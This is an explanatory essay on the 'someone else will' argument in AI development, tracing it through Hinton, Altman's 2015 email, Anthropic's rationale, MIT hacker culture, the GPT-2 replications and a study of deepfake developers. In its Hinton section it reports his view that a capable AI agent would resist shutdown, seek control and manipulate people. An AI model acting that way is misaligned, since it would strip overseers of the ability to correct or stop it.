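# Hacker culture, the pull of forbidden research and the "if I don't, someone else will" argument in AI development

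## What is the "someone else will" argument, and who in AI has made it?

The "someone else will" argument defends risky work by claiming that doing it is acceptable, or matters little, because another person or group would do it otherwise. It is also called the replacement argument, and economists call it the "replacement excuse". It is common among people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including many who believe the technology could do enormous harm. It often accompanies a hacker's conviction that curious people should be free to take a system apart and improve it, and a researcher's delight in a hard problem, however the solution may later be used.

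### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton gave the argument its best-known wording on 1 May 2023. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. Hinton, a computer scientist, began working in 1972 on neural networks, programs that loosely imitate the brain's web of cells and learn from large amounts of data. Today's chatbots are built on that research. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company, and left in the spring of 2023.

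Hinton called this argument an excuse and a consolation. He did not try to prove it or say who else would have done the work, or how soon. He was more specific at the 2025 T-EDGE conference, where the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao asked whether he regretted his part in AI. According to the transcript in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he distinguished the guilty regret of people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong from regret in hindsight. He admitted to a little regret in hindsight but no guilt. He thought scientific progress would have taken much longer without Newton or Einstein, but that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two".

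Economists and philosophers have terms for what Hinton was estimating. The *counterfactual impact* of an act is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if that person had not. *Replaceability* is how far, and how soon, another person or group would do the same work. The more replaceable the worker, the smaller the counterfactual impact of the work. If Hinton is right about himself, the counterfactual impact of a career that helped to found modern AI is that the world got it a fortnight early. (His own recollection that perhaps a hundred people worldwide then worked on such ideas is one reason to doubt the figure.)

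His answer to Zhao combines the replacement argument with a defence of ignorance. He said he had expected AI to be mainly good and had not been very aware of the risks. Either defence could hold without the other. A researcher who enters the field now, after a decade of public warnings from people like Hinton, cannot plead ignorance and has to rely on the replacement argument alone.

People who build AI might need a defence because of the dangers Hinton describes. His main fear is that AI systems will become more capable than people and take control from them. He told Zhao that a useful AI agent (a system that acts in the world rather than only answering questions) must be able to set itself intermediate goals, as a traveller to America must first get to an airport. Staying in existence is an intermediate goal for almost any final goal, so a capable agent would come to resist being switched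 off even if nobody had asked it to. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton made a similar point about power two days after the New York Times interview. He said that more control helps with nearly every other aim, and that a system much cleverer than people would be very good at manipulating them. He also worries about "bad actors" who deliberately use AI for harm.

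In the same talk, Hinton explained why he thought somebody else would have done it. He said it might be rational to stop developing AI, but it was naive to expect that anyone would, because Google competes with Microsoft and the United States competes with China. He called the outcome "just inevitable" under such a system. But he also said that everyone is in the same boat if AI takes over, so people should be able to cooperate to prevent it. So the inevitability he described came from rivalry, and an agreement among the rivals could in principle remove it.

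Hinton has kept to the argument since. "It would have been developed without me," he told BBC Newsnight, in an interview covered by The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’*, though he also said it made him very sad to have put his life into something now so dangerous. He went further in a 2026 Guardian interview, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, saying that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". Both remarks can be true, because a group can do something that harms all its members even if each of them is right that it would have happened without him.

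### Altman's email

Sam Altman had made the same factual claim eight years before Hinton's interview, as a reason to start an AI project. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against him, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reproduces it in full in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the staff would earn something like start-up pay if it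 worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". By December they had announced OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

Altman's email, only four short paragraphs long, gave no grounds for thinking that AI was unstoppable or that Google was a bad company to get there first. Later messages, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, include some of the missing reasons. On 24 June 2015 Altman wrote that the new group should create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", a "distributed" future that seemed to him the safest, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk wrote in February 2016 that a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news", because he believed its philosophy was that a single mind should rule the world. The two men worried mostly about Google concentrating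 power, and hardly discussed whether it would be more or less careful than a newcomer about accidents.

They also left out how their own entry would affect everyone else. Within a month of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers raised a version of this concern with Musk, warning that giving AI research away might increase the danger to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founding scientists, answered that it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer. His answer addressed publishing but not the broader possibility that one more well-funded competitor makes all the competitors hurry.

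The founders' agreement about who could more safely control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can) did not last either. In September 2017 Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk about his wish to control the organisation. They told him they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could use AGI to create a dictatorship, and that for the same reason it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

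### Anthropic's founding rationale

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the fullest account of why people who fear AI should build it. Several of its founders previously led the training of GPT-3, one of the first large language models, at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives roughly the following argument for the company's existence. AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computation, so rapid progress will probably continue. Nobody knows how to train a very powerful system to behave well reliably, and people may soon be no better at spotting their machines' bad decisions than a chess novice is at spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. Safety research is therefore urgent, and much of it requires access to the most capable systems, so it needs an organisation that can work with those systems and puts safety first.

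The belief that safety research needs the most capable systems gives worried researchers a reason to start a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic gave several reasons for this belief. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques work only on large models, such as having AI systems debate one another so that a person can judge the result. Researchers also need to see how a technique's behaviour changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from research on large models.

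A frontier developer also has to do *capabilities research*, which Anthropic defined as research that makes AI systems generally better at any task, such as writing or game playing. Anthropic distinguished this from research on whether systems are honest and harmless. People in the field still argue about whether training a model with human ratings of its answers counted as safety work, since it also made the models easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off": research meant to make AI safer could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but too much caution could leave safety-minded researchers studying obsolete systems. Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, and that after training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, it did not release it until publicly available systems had narrowed the gap.

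Anthropic did not argue in the essay that others would build the technology if it did not. It forecast that progress would continue and wrote that one must prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". But that forecast included Anthropic's own future actions, because the growth in computation it extrapolated came from developers deciding to train bigger models, and Anthropic was about to become one of those developers. The essay does not estimate how much of that growth other developers would produce without Anthropic.

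The missing claim appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training Claude. Anthropic called its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", it wrote, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. This is the replacement argument, made conditional on powerful AI coming anyway. For support, Anthropic referred readers to the 2023 essay, which makes a good case that safety research needs frontier models but assumes, without arguing for it, that those models are coming.

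The software designer Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his public notes on the 2023 essay, found it unpersuasive for another reason. He wrote that Anthropic had not discussed the enormous incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders, employees and the company itself would face. Nor had it discussed how its actions would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its safety research. His criticism is a little harsh, since the essay mentions competitive races and describes the company's restraint about publishing and release. But a company can revise such policies when money is at stake. Anthropic itself wrote in 2026 that commercial success is central to its mission, because the income pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

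### Two versions of the argument

Hinton on one side and Altman and Anthropic on the other share a premise, that AI will arrive whatever the speaker does. They draw different things from it. Hinton's remark is an instance of the *no-difference version*, in which the outcome will be the same whoever does the work. Written out in full, it runs:

1. If I do not do this work, someone else will. (Factual)
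2. They will do it about as soon and in about the same way, so the outcome will be about the same. (Factual)
3. If my doing something leaves the outcome about the same as it would otherwise have been, I do no wrong by contributing to that outcome. (Moral)
4. Therefore I do no wrong by contributing to whatever harm this work leads to. (Conclusion)

Altman's email and Anthropic's bet are examples of the *safer-hands version* of the argument: someone will do it, and it is better that we do because we are more careful.

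1. If we do not build powerful AI, someone else will. (Factual)
2. We would build it more carefully, or use it better, than whoever would otherwise lead. (Partly factual, partly a judgement about what counts as better)
3. Our taking part makes a bad outcome less likely overall, even after we count its effects on the speed and behaviour of everyone else. (Factual)
4. It is right to take part in dangerous work when taking part makes a bad outcome less likely than staying out would. (Moral)
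5. Therefore it is right for us to build powerful AI. (Conclusion)

People who make the safer-hands version of the argument usually say they would be more careful and conclude that they should enter the field, without addressing the overall effect of their entry. A company can be the most careful in the field and still make a catastrophe more likely by entering it. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if the company stays out, and that its good practices, once it is among the leaders, would lower this to 8 per cent. If its entry also makes rivals rush and cut their testing, and this adds 3 percentage points, the total is 11 per cent.

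The claim to be more careful is hard to check because the people who make it are judging themselves, and industry insiders disagree about who would be safest. Altman wanted anyone but Google to be first. According to Prakash, Hinton called Google a "proper steward" of the technology when he left the company in 2023, and expected it to be more careful than Microsoft, by then OpenAI's chief backer. In the 2026 interview that Tom's Guide quoted, Hinton said that Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks and would "rather have the money".

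The two versions also conflict. The speaker's counterfactual impact is close to zero in the no-difference version but large and good in the safer-hands version, where it matters who does the work. Evidence for either version is therefore evidence against the other. Anthropic's presence at the frontier protects nobody if AI companies are interchangeable. But if they differ enough for its presence to matter, an engineer at a careless company cannot claim that the outcome would be the same whoever did the work.

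Someone can hold a bit of both versions by believing that they can't control whether powerful AI arrives but can influence how it does. That is coherent, but it gives up the comfort Hinton took from the argument, since a person who can affect how AI arrives can also affect it for the worse. The versions can also apply at different levels. An employee might think that the company makes a large difference but that any single employee makes almost none, because the company would fill the job within weeks. That employee can hardly count the company's good influence as a personal reason to stay, which bears on the resignations of 2026.

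The no-difference version can at most remove blame. It gives nobody a reason to do the work, because it implies that the world would be no worse off if they quit. The safer-hands version does give a reason and, if the stakes are as high as its proponents believe, perhaps a duty. This stronger conclusion needs much better evidence, above all about how a new developer changes the way the others behave.

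## What is the hacker ethic, and how did it reach AI research?

The hacker ethic is a set of values that developed among programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1960. Its followers believed that anyone should be free to study and improve a machine, and that skill mattered more than rank. A *hacker*, in this original sense, is someone who explores and reworks technical systems for pleasure and challenge. The narrower meaning, someone who breaks into computers, came later. The ethic reached AI research almost at once because several of the first hackers worked in MIT's AI laboratory, and it spread further with the software that programmers shared.

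### Night work at MIT

The journalist Steven Levy, in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984), traced hacker culture to members of a student model-railway club who got access to the TX-0, one of MIT's computers. Official users had the machine during the day, so the hackers signed up for the early morning. Bob Saunders would get an hour at two or three in the morning and spend the rest of the night working out why his program had crashed. The hackers often wrote programs that had no use, because they thought a clever program needed no further justification. When Peter Samson wrote one that turned ordinary numbers into Roman numerals, Jack Dennis, who had written some of the machine's basic software, admired the skill but asked why anyone would want to do such a thing.

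John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky founded the AI laboratory, and Minsky hired several hackers to write its software, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM. Levy writes that a professor would start a project or wonder aloud whether something was possible, and the hackers would do it if it interested them. Alan Kotok took on McCarthy's chess program in this way. Nobody had much reason to ask whether a program was too dangerous to write, since the TX-0 had only 4,096 words of memory and a chess program could do no real harm.

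Richard Stallman (1986) described in *RMS lecture at KTH (Sweden), 1986* how the laboratory's programmers built these habits into their own operating system, the Incompatible Timesharing System (ITS). They left out file protection, so any user could read or change any file. They thought managers mostly used such protection to gain power over everyone else, and that without it, whoever noticed a fault could fix it at once. Outsiders could log in too, and if a guest began changing the system's own programs, the staff took it as a sign of promise and corrected his work. To limit abuse, the system let any user watch what any other was doing. Somebody usually noticed a troublemaker, and if his friends couldn't restrain him, the staff temporarily cut off access from his location.

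In the 2010 anniversary edition of *Hackers*, Levy wrote that a hacker regards a closed door as "an insult". Stallman saw a cart carrying a block of iron that hackers had used on the office door of a professor who had locked up one of the few terminals. The hackers collected keys by the pound and took the parts they needed to repair a broken computer. They did not think of this as stealing, though they were scrupulously honest in other matters. Russ Noftsker, the laboratory's administrator, decided that stronger locks only made the challenge more attractive, so he settled for an unspoken agreement to tolerate trespass as long as nobody talked about it.

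The hackers' improvements could harm people who had not agreed to them. One night Stewart Nelson and a few others rewired a shared computer, the PDP-1, to give it a new instruction, and tested it with the software they used themselves. The next day Margaret Hamilton, who later took charge of the onboard computers for the Apollo moon missions, found that her weather program had stopped working. She relied on different software, which the hackers disliked and had not thought to test. The damage was limited to one program, and the hackers worked in the same building as the person it affected. They were reprimanded, but the laboratory's ban on tampering gradually lapsed because Minsky and his colleagues could see that the night work was teaching the hackers to design hardware.

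### Levy's six tenets

The MIT hackers issued no manifesto. Levy wrote their beliefs down for them, as six tenets.

1. *Access to computers, and to anything that might teach you how the world works, should be unlimited.* Levy called the underlying rule the "Hands-On Imperative": people learn by taking things apart. Someone who believes this does not ask for permission first. Whoever wants to close something off has to justify it.
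2. *All information should be free.* At MIT this saved labour, since nobody had to write a program that a colleague had already written. Some hackers allowed no exceptions, and on that reading it is wrong to hold back a result because somebody might misuse it.
3. *Mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.* A rule has little weight merely because a university, company or government made it. A decentralised community also has nobody who could order a halt.
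4. *Judge hackers by their hacking*, and not by degrees, age, race or position. Peter Deutsch was welcome at the TX-0 when he was twelve. By the same standard, a worried outsider who cannot program gets little hearing.
5. *You can create art and beauty on a computer.* The hackers competed to shorten a routine for printing decimal numbers. A clumsy programmer might need a hundred instructions, the good ones got it down to about fifty, and then a hacker named Jenson posted a version with forty-six. Nobody needed the shorter routine very badly. The elegance was reason enough to look for it.
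6. *Computers can change your life for the better.* People who expect computing to do good will tend to see any delay as a loss.

None of the six principles gives a hacker a reason to stop. This mattered little at MIT, where the machines were weak, the hackers could reverse a bad change, and everybody knew who had made it. These conditions no longer hold when someone publishes a powerful program for strangers to copy.

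Levy's account is also flattering. As Communications of the ACM points out, the hackers despised hierarchy and commerce but lived on money from the Department of Defense. In the late 1960s protesters gathered outside to oppose computing's part in the Vietnam War, and the hackers, by then working behind steel barricades and electronic locks, could not see what it had to do with them. Their openness also depended on privilege, since MIT had computers to spare and the group was entirely male. Their colleague Joseph Weizenbaum compared them to compulsive gamblers. Stallman doubted that hackers in general had an ethic. He said in MONDO 2000's *Richard Stallman* (1989) that the MIT AI laboratory had certainly had one, under which results mattered and rules did not.

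### Curiosity as a defence, and freedom as a licence

In January 1986, shortly after his arrest, Loyd Blankenship published *The Conscience of a Hacker* (1986) in the underground magazine Phrack under the name The Mentor. The essay defends people who explore other people's computers. Blankenship wrote of clever pupils, bored at school, who found in computers the knowledge they had wanted. He said that his crime was "that of curiosity", that hackers judge people by what they say and think, and that the society calling them criminals built atomic bombs and waged wars. People still read the essay, and Schneier on Security's *1980s Hacker Manifesto* (2026) marked its fortieth anniversary with a long extract.

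The values are close to those Levy described, but the setting had changed. At MIT, the hacker who came in through the ceiling and the person whose office it was both wanted the computers to work. The owner of a distant machine had no such understanding with the stranger exploring it. A good motive such as curiosity may make the explorer less blameworthy, but it doesn't help the owner.

Blankenship also came close to the replacement argument. In his closing lines, which circulate separately as *A Mentor's Last Words*, he defiantly told the authorities that they might stop him but "you can't stop us all", because hackers are all alike. If hackers are interchangeable, arresting one of them changes nothing. Hinton also relied on the claim that one person's absence would make no difference, but he used it to console himself.

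Stallman took the ethic in another direction. In the early 1980s, private companies hired away nearly all the AI laboratory's good programmers, who he said only had to stop sharing their work to get rich. He responded by starting GNU, a project to create software that anyone could use, copy and change. At a 1984 conference, he compared closed software to a house with a locked basement that only the builder can open, according to the GNU Project's *Richard Stallman at the First Hackers Conference in 1984*.

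Free software licences turned one laboratory's habits into legal terms for people outside it. The most basic of these terms, which programmers call "Freedom 0", is the right to run a program for any purpose, including a harmful one. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence that forbids use in torture. The foundation argues that nobody could enforce the ban, and that if authors each added their own prohibitions, such as on war or meat production, users could not comply with them all and would go back to closed software. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes similar licences, accepts that freedom for everyone includes freedom for evil people.

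These are good reasons not to put moral conditions in a licence, but much weaker reasons to publish a particular program, because an author who expects it to cause serious harm can decline to write or release it.

### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

AI researchers adopted the norm of sharing along with their tools, many of which are open source. In February 2019 OpenAI departed from that norm by withholding the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing text. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, OpenAI was concerned that people would use the model to impersonate others or to produce misleading news articles and spam. OpenAI published a smaller version with a technical description and planned to release larger ones in stages.

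Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the full model before OpenAI released it. They wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no experience with language models and had found the work fairly easy, so an overwhelming number of other people could do it too. They also cited research showing that large language models are the best available tool for countering text that such models generate, and therefore concluded that releasing their copy was a reasonable first step against abuse. Vanya Cohen, one of the two, said the release would help researchers guard against future misuse, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

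The students showed that somebody else could build GPT-2 by doing it themselves. But AVID notes that they worked from information OpenAI had released and from other people's open-source code, which is partly why they could so easily do what OpenAI had done. The fact that many people could copy the model also doesn't mean that somebody with bad intentions would have done so just as soon. And a finished model is useful to people who could never have trained one.

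Connor Leahy, then a student, made his own copy of GPT-2 but decided not to release it. According to his account in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he trained it for about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. He published his code and meant to release the full model too, but he asked readers to send him any argument that might change his mind, and some persuaded him to hold off. Withholding the model mattered less than it might have, since he reported in *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original. Still, nobody had the power to forbid the release, and he responded to persuasion when a hacker would probably have resented an order.

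Leahy has moved a long way within this culture. According to the encyclopaedia article *Connor Leahy*, he co-founded EleutherAI and later became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. EleutherAI trains large language models and gives them away because, it argues, safety researchers outside the big companies need such models to study. Anthropic uses almost the same premise to justify a company that keeps its models closed. Safety researchers' need for access does not settle who else should have it.

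OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then, people could already get models of that size, so the delay was useful only as practice for a model that might be more dangerous.

### The deepfake developers

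In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) examined how open-source developers think about a tool with an obvious harmful use. The developers' project makes software for deepfakes, videos in which a program replaces one person's face with another's. The researchers cite an earlier count that found 96 per cent of deepfakes online were nonconsensual pornography. The project's leaders had publicly condemned such uses, and the researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics.

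David Gray Widder interviewed eleven people, including developers, moderators and users. Most interviews were online calls of 30 to 93 minutes, and two were by text chat. The team also observed the project's chat rooms and its work on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The team grouped what people said into themes, and went back to the transcripts to revise the themes as new ones appeared.

Participants treated Freedom 0 almost as a fact of nature. One leader regretted that he could not control how people used the software, since free software has no restrictions. He had helped to choose the licence, but he spoke as if nobody had chosen it. Changing it would have been hard, because many past contributors, some of them anonymous, would have had to consent. Others objected to building in technical safeguards because anyone could remove them from the code, and one felt that forcing safeguards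 on people would "invade" their systems.

Many participants also thought the technology was inevitable, and they applied the replacement argument to themselves, their project and whole countries. One said that deepfakes were going to come about "whether or not I participated". Another listed rival programs that people could use if the project shut down that day. One leader believed that somebody had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but said that person would otherwise have found another app. Some thought regulation was pointless because other countries and groups would carry on regardless. Several added that tools are neutral and that nobody blames the paint manufacturer for an offensive painting.

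Despite their fatalistic theory, the leaders banned people who asked for help with pornographic deepfakes and refused them technical support. One participant thought built-in restrictions would stop many people, because those who want such videos mostly want the result and have little interest in how the program works. If so, the developers' choices do affect the outcome, even though a skilled programmer could get round any restriction. A leader argued more convincingly against restrictions, saying that users might move to a *fork*, a separate copy of the code, whose managers had no ethical rules at all. The strength of this safer-hands argument depends on how many users would really move.

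The project put the software first. One leader sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that people were using his program for pornography. He said he tried to ignore those parts because the reports helped him improve the software. Outside pressure had more effect. After GitHub put the project behind a login wall, the project's leaders adopted a code of conduct and removed pornographic images from its pages to get the wall taken down.

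The study covers eleven men in one community, and Widder and colleagues warn against generalising from it to open source as a whole. Interviews also cannot show whether belief in inevitability led anyone to join the project or came afterwards, as a way to feel better about it. The study does establish that people raised on Freedom 0 can easily combine it with the replacement argument. That argument is also unusually plausible in open source, because copies of published code survive on other people's computers whatever the original developers later do, so each developer who publishes makes the argument stronger for the next.

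### What survives at the frontier companies

The leading AI companies might seem to owe little to the hackers, because they are closed, hierarchical and extremely expensive to run. OpenAI's founders planned its retreat from openness within a month of announcing the organisation. In January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and pointed him to a blog post that argued against doing so. Hassabis's name appears in the copy of the exchange in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

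Musk passed the message to Ilya Sutskever, who summarised the post's reasoning. If AI goes through a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap from modest to overwhelming ability, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one first. Sutskever agreed, and wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis had written.

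Sutskever thought that sharing was still the right policy for the short and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". He evidently expected the researchers he wanted to hire to care about openness, as the hackers had, but he saw it as a way to attract them that OpenAI could give up later. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell, so it would be too cynical to treat the safety argument as a cover for commercial secrecy, though the argument did suit the company's commercial interests later.

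Mistrust of authority survived in a changed form. The hackers distrusted anyone who could lock a terminal away, while OpenAI's founders distrusted Google and later each other. Yet the founders responded by building another powerful organisation, and in 2020 Altman wrote that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars". The hands-on imperative now applies mostly to employees. Outside users of a closed model send in a request and get back a result, much like the arrangement the MIT hackers despised in the 1960s, when IBM's customers handed over their punch cards and waited.

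The other tenets don't require openness. A closed company can judge people by their skill, admire an elegant solution and believe that computers improve lives, and the AI companies certainly profess the last of these. A few emails between founders are poor evidence of how deeply their staff hold such values. AI research also has origins outside hacker culture. The neural networks behind today's models developed largely outside Minsky's laboratory, and people enjoyed difficult problems long before there were computers.

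The "if I don't, someone else will" argument fits a closed company less well than an open-source project. The deepfake developers could point to code that anyone might copy within minutes. A company that guards its methods does so at least partly because it believes secrecy will slow its rivals, and to that extent it cannot also claim that someone else would have done the same work just as soon.

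## What draws researchers to work they think may be dangerous?

Researchers have given many reasons for taking up work they thought was dangerous, including the beauty of the problem, the power it would give them, curiosity, fear of an enemy and hope of a great benefit. The argument "if I don't, someone else will" is a justification for the work rather than a motive for doing it. A physicist may design a bomb because the design fascinates her, then defend the work by saying that others would have done it anyway. Even if she is right, that doesn't explain why she wanted to design it.

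### Oppenheimer and the sweet design

The best-known testimony comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In April 1954 a government board was deciding whether he could keep his access to secret work. One accusation was that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that he and other official advisers had opposed in 1949. He told the board that when people come across something "technically sweet", they make it and argue about its use only after they have succeeded. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) repeats the line as a remark about "the bomb", but he was explaining why he had dropped his objections to the hydrogen bomb. He thought the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

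He returned to the subject on 16 April, in an exchange reprinted in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). The board's chairman, Gordon Gray, suggested Oppenheimer must have worried more about the weapon as it became more practicable. Oppenheimer answered that his feeling about developing it had changed in the opposite direction. He said the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could argue against having the weapon at all. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb.

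An elegant design may tempt a physicist, but it is also a sign that the weapon will work. Soviet physicists could then find it too, and a government may feel that it has to get there first. Oppenheimer's statement that once he saw how to do it, "one had to at least make the thing" could reflect either the temptation or the fear of falling behind. He also had a reason to stress the engineering in front of this board, because objecting on technical grounds in 1949 would not have been disloyal. Even in 1949 he had not wanted to abandon the idea. That October he wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow adviser, that he doubted the "miserable thing" would work or could reach a target except by ox cart, but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it.

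Other witnesses gave a plainer reason for building the weapon, which was the fear that an enemy would get it first. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the physicist Luis Alvarez said his "overpowering reason" was the fear of waking up to headlines about a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested off Siberia. John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, recalled similar pressure during work on the atomic bomb, when he and his colleagues believed that Germany was far ahead and that the first country to get the bomb would win the war.

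Fear and fascination can also motivate the same person at different times. The Nation's *Mythologizing the Bomb* describes scientists at Los Alamos solving one design problem after another, with an excitement that was not always emotionally connected to the weapon's purpose. A physicist could have come to the laboratory out of fear of Germany, then become too absorbed in the problems to think much about why he was there.

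### Dyson, Hinton, de Garis and Musk

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who once worked on a plan to propel a spaceship with nuclear explosions, described an attraction to power more than to puzzles. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), as quoted on the site WIST, he spoke of "the glitter of nuclear weapons", which he had felt himself and called "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". He talked of releasing the energy that fuels the stars and lifting a million tons of rock into the sky. He thought such "technical arrogance" gave people an illusion of limitless power and was in some ways responsible for all our troubles.

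Geoffrey Hinton echoed Oppenheimer in 2015, at a conference at the Royal Society in London. A New Yorker reporter heard him talking to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of machines cleverer than people. Hinton said he didn't expect AI before 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton answered, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

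This exchange conflicts somewhat with Hinton's claim of ignorance at the T-EDGE conference ten years later. In 2015 he already expected governments to misuse AI. When The New Yorker's reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he added that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a danger expected after 2070 is easy to put out of mind. But ignorance, one of his defences for having done the work, looks weaker than he remembered. In 2015 he also said that "the usual arguments" were not his real reason, eight years before he publicly consoled himself with "the normal excuse".

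Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who tried to build artificial brains, wrote for decades about the danger of ultra-intelligent machines while working to bring them about. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), written when he was in a "Brain Builder Group" in Kyoto, he discussed the moral dilemmas of these machines, which he called "artilects" (artificial intellects). By the time of *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he headed a group of the same name at a company called Starlab, and his team was starting on an artificial brain. He later directed a "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University. In *The Artilect War*, which lists that affiliation, he forecast that humanity would divide bitterly over whether to build artilects.

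De Garis agreed when a Vice interviewer pointed out that he was making an artificial brain himself. He said that building artilects would risk human extinction and that a war over them could kill billions of people, but that it would be "tragic" to freeze humanity's development at its "puny present level". He didn't say that someone else would build them anyway. In 2001 he had written that machines would probably overtake people this century "if humanity chooses to allow it to happen", so he saw it as a choice and was open about which side he had taken. He was motivated by an ideal of what minds might become rather than by a taste for hard problems.

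Elon Musk gave perhaps the oddest reason in July 2025, while demonstrating Grok 4, a chatbot made by his company xAI. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk thought AI would most likely be good for humanity. He had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Two years earlier he had given a more strategic reason, saying that general AI looked certain to come, so that one could be "a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome (Fortune, 2023). A spectator could also want to be alive to see what happens, so the 2025 remark is better evidence of how Musk lives with the risk than of why he founded a company.

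### Absorption in a problem

Oppenheimer and Hinton seem to have been describing what the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who began studying enjoyment in the 1970s, called *flow*, a concentration so complete that people lose track of time and enjoy the activity whatever comes of it. Flow occurs when a task's difficulty matches a person's skill. People become anxious if the task is much too hard and bored if it is too easy. This would explain why a hopeless design repelled Oppenheimer and a workable one attracted him. It may also explain how researchers can forget the consequences of their work, since flow by definition involves enjoying an activity regardless of its outcome.

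Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, used this theory in a survey of people who write open-source software. They sampled from SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source projects, and left out those with no code yet or only one developer. They emailed personal invitations in October 2001 and April 2002. About a third of the people they reached replied, giving 684 usable responses from 287 projects. The respondents were 30 years old on average, and 97.5 per cent were men.

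Of the open-source developers Lakhani and Wolf surveyed, about 87 per cent received no direct payment for the project they were asked about, though about 40 per cent counted as paid in a broader sense because their supervisors knew they worked on it during office hours. Another 17 per cent worked on it in their employer's time without their supervisor's knowledge. On average, respondents had spent 14 hours on all their open-source projects in the previous week. When asked to compare the project with the time in their lives when they had felt most creative, more than 61 per cent called it equally creative or more so, with no significant difference between paid developers and volunteers. How creative they felt was the strongest predictor of how many hours they put in, ahead of the career benefits that economists had emphasised.

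The survey is good evidence that people will work long hours on difficult technical problems because they enjoy it. It can't establish that the enjoyment came first, because people may come to feel creative about whatever they spend their evenings on. It also covers only people who had joined a project and stayed long enough to be listed as developers. About two decades later, *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021) asked 242 contributors questions from this survey and two others of the period. Motives had shifted as open source matured, and individuals' reasons changed as they kept contributing. So a researcher's current reasons for doing the work may not explain why they started.

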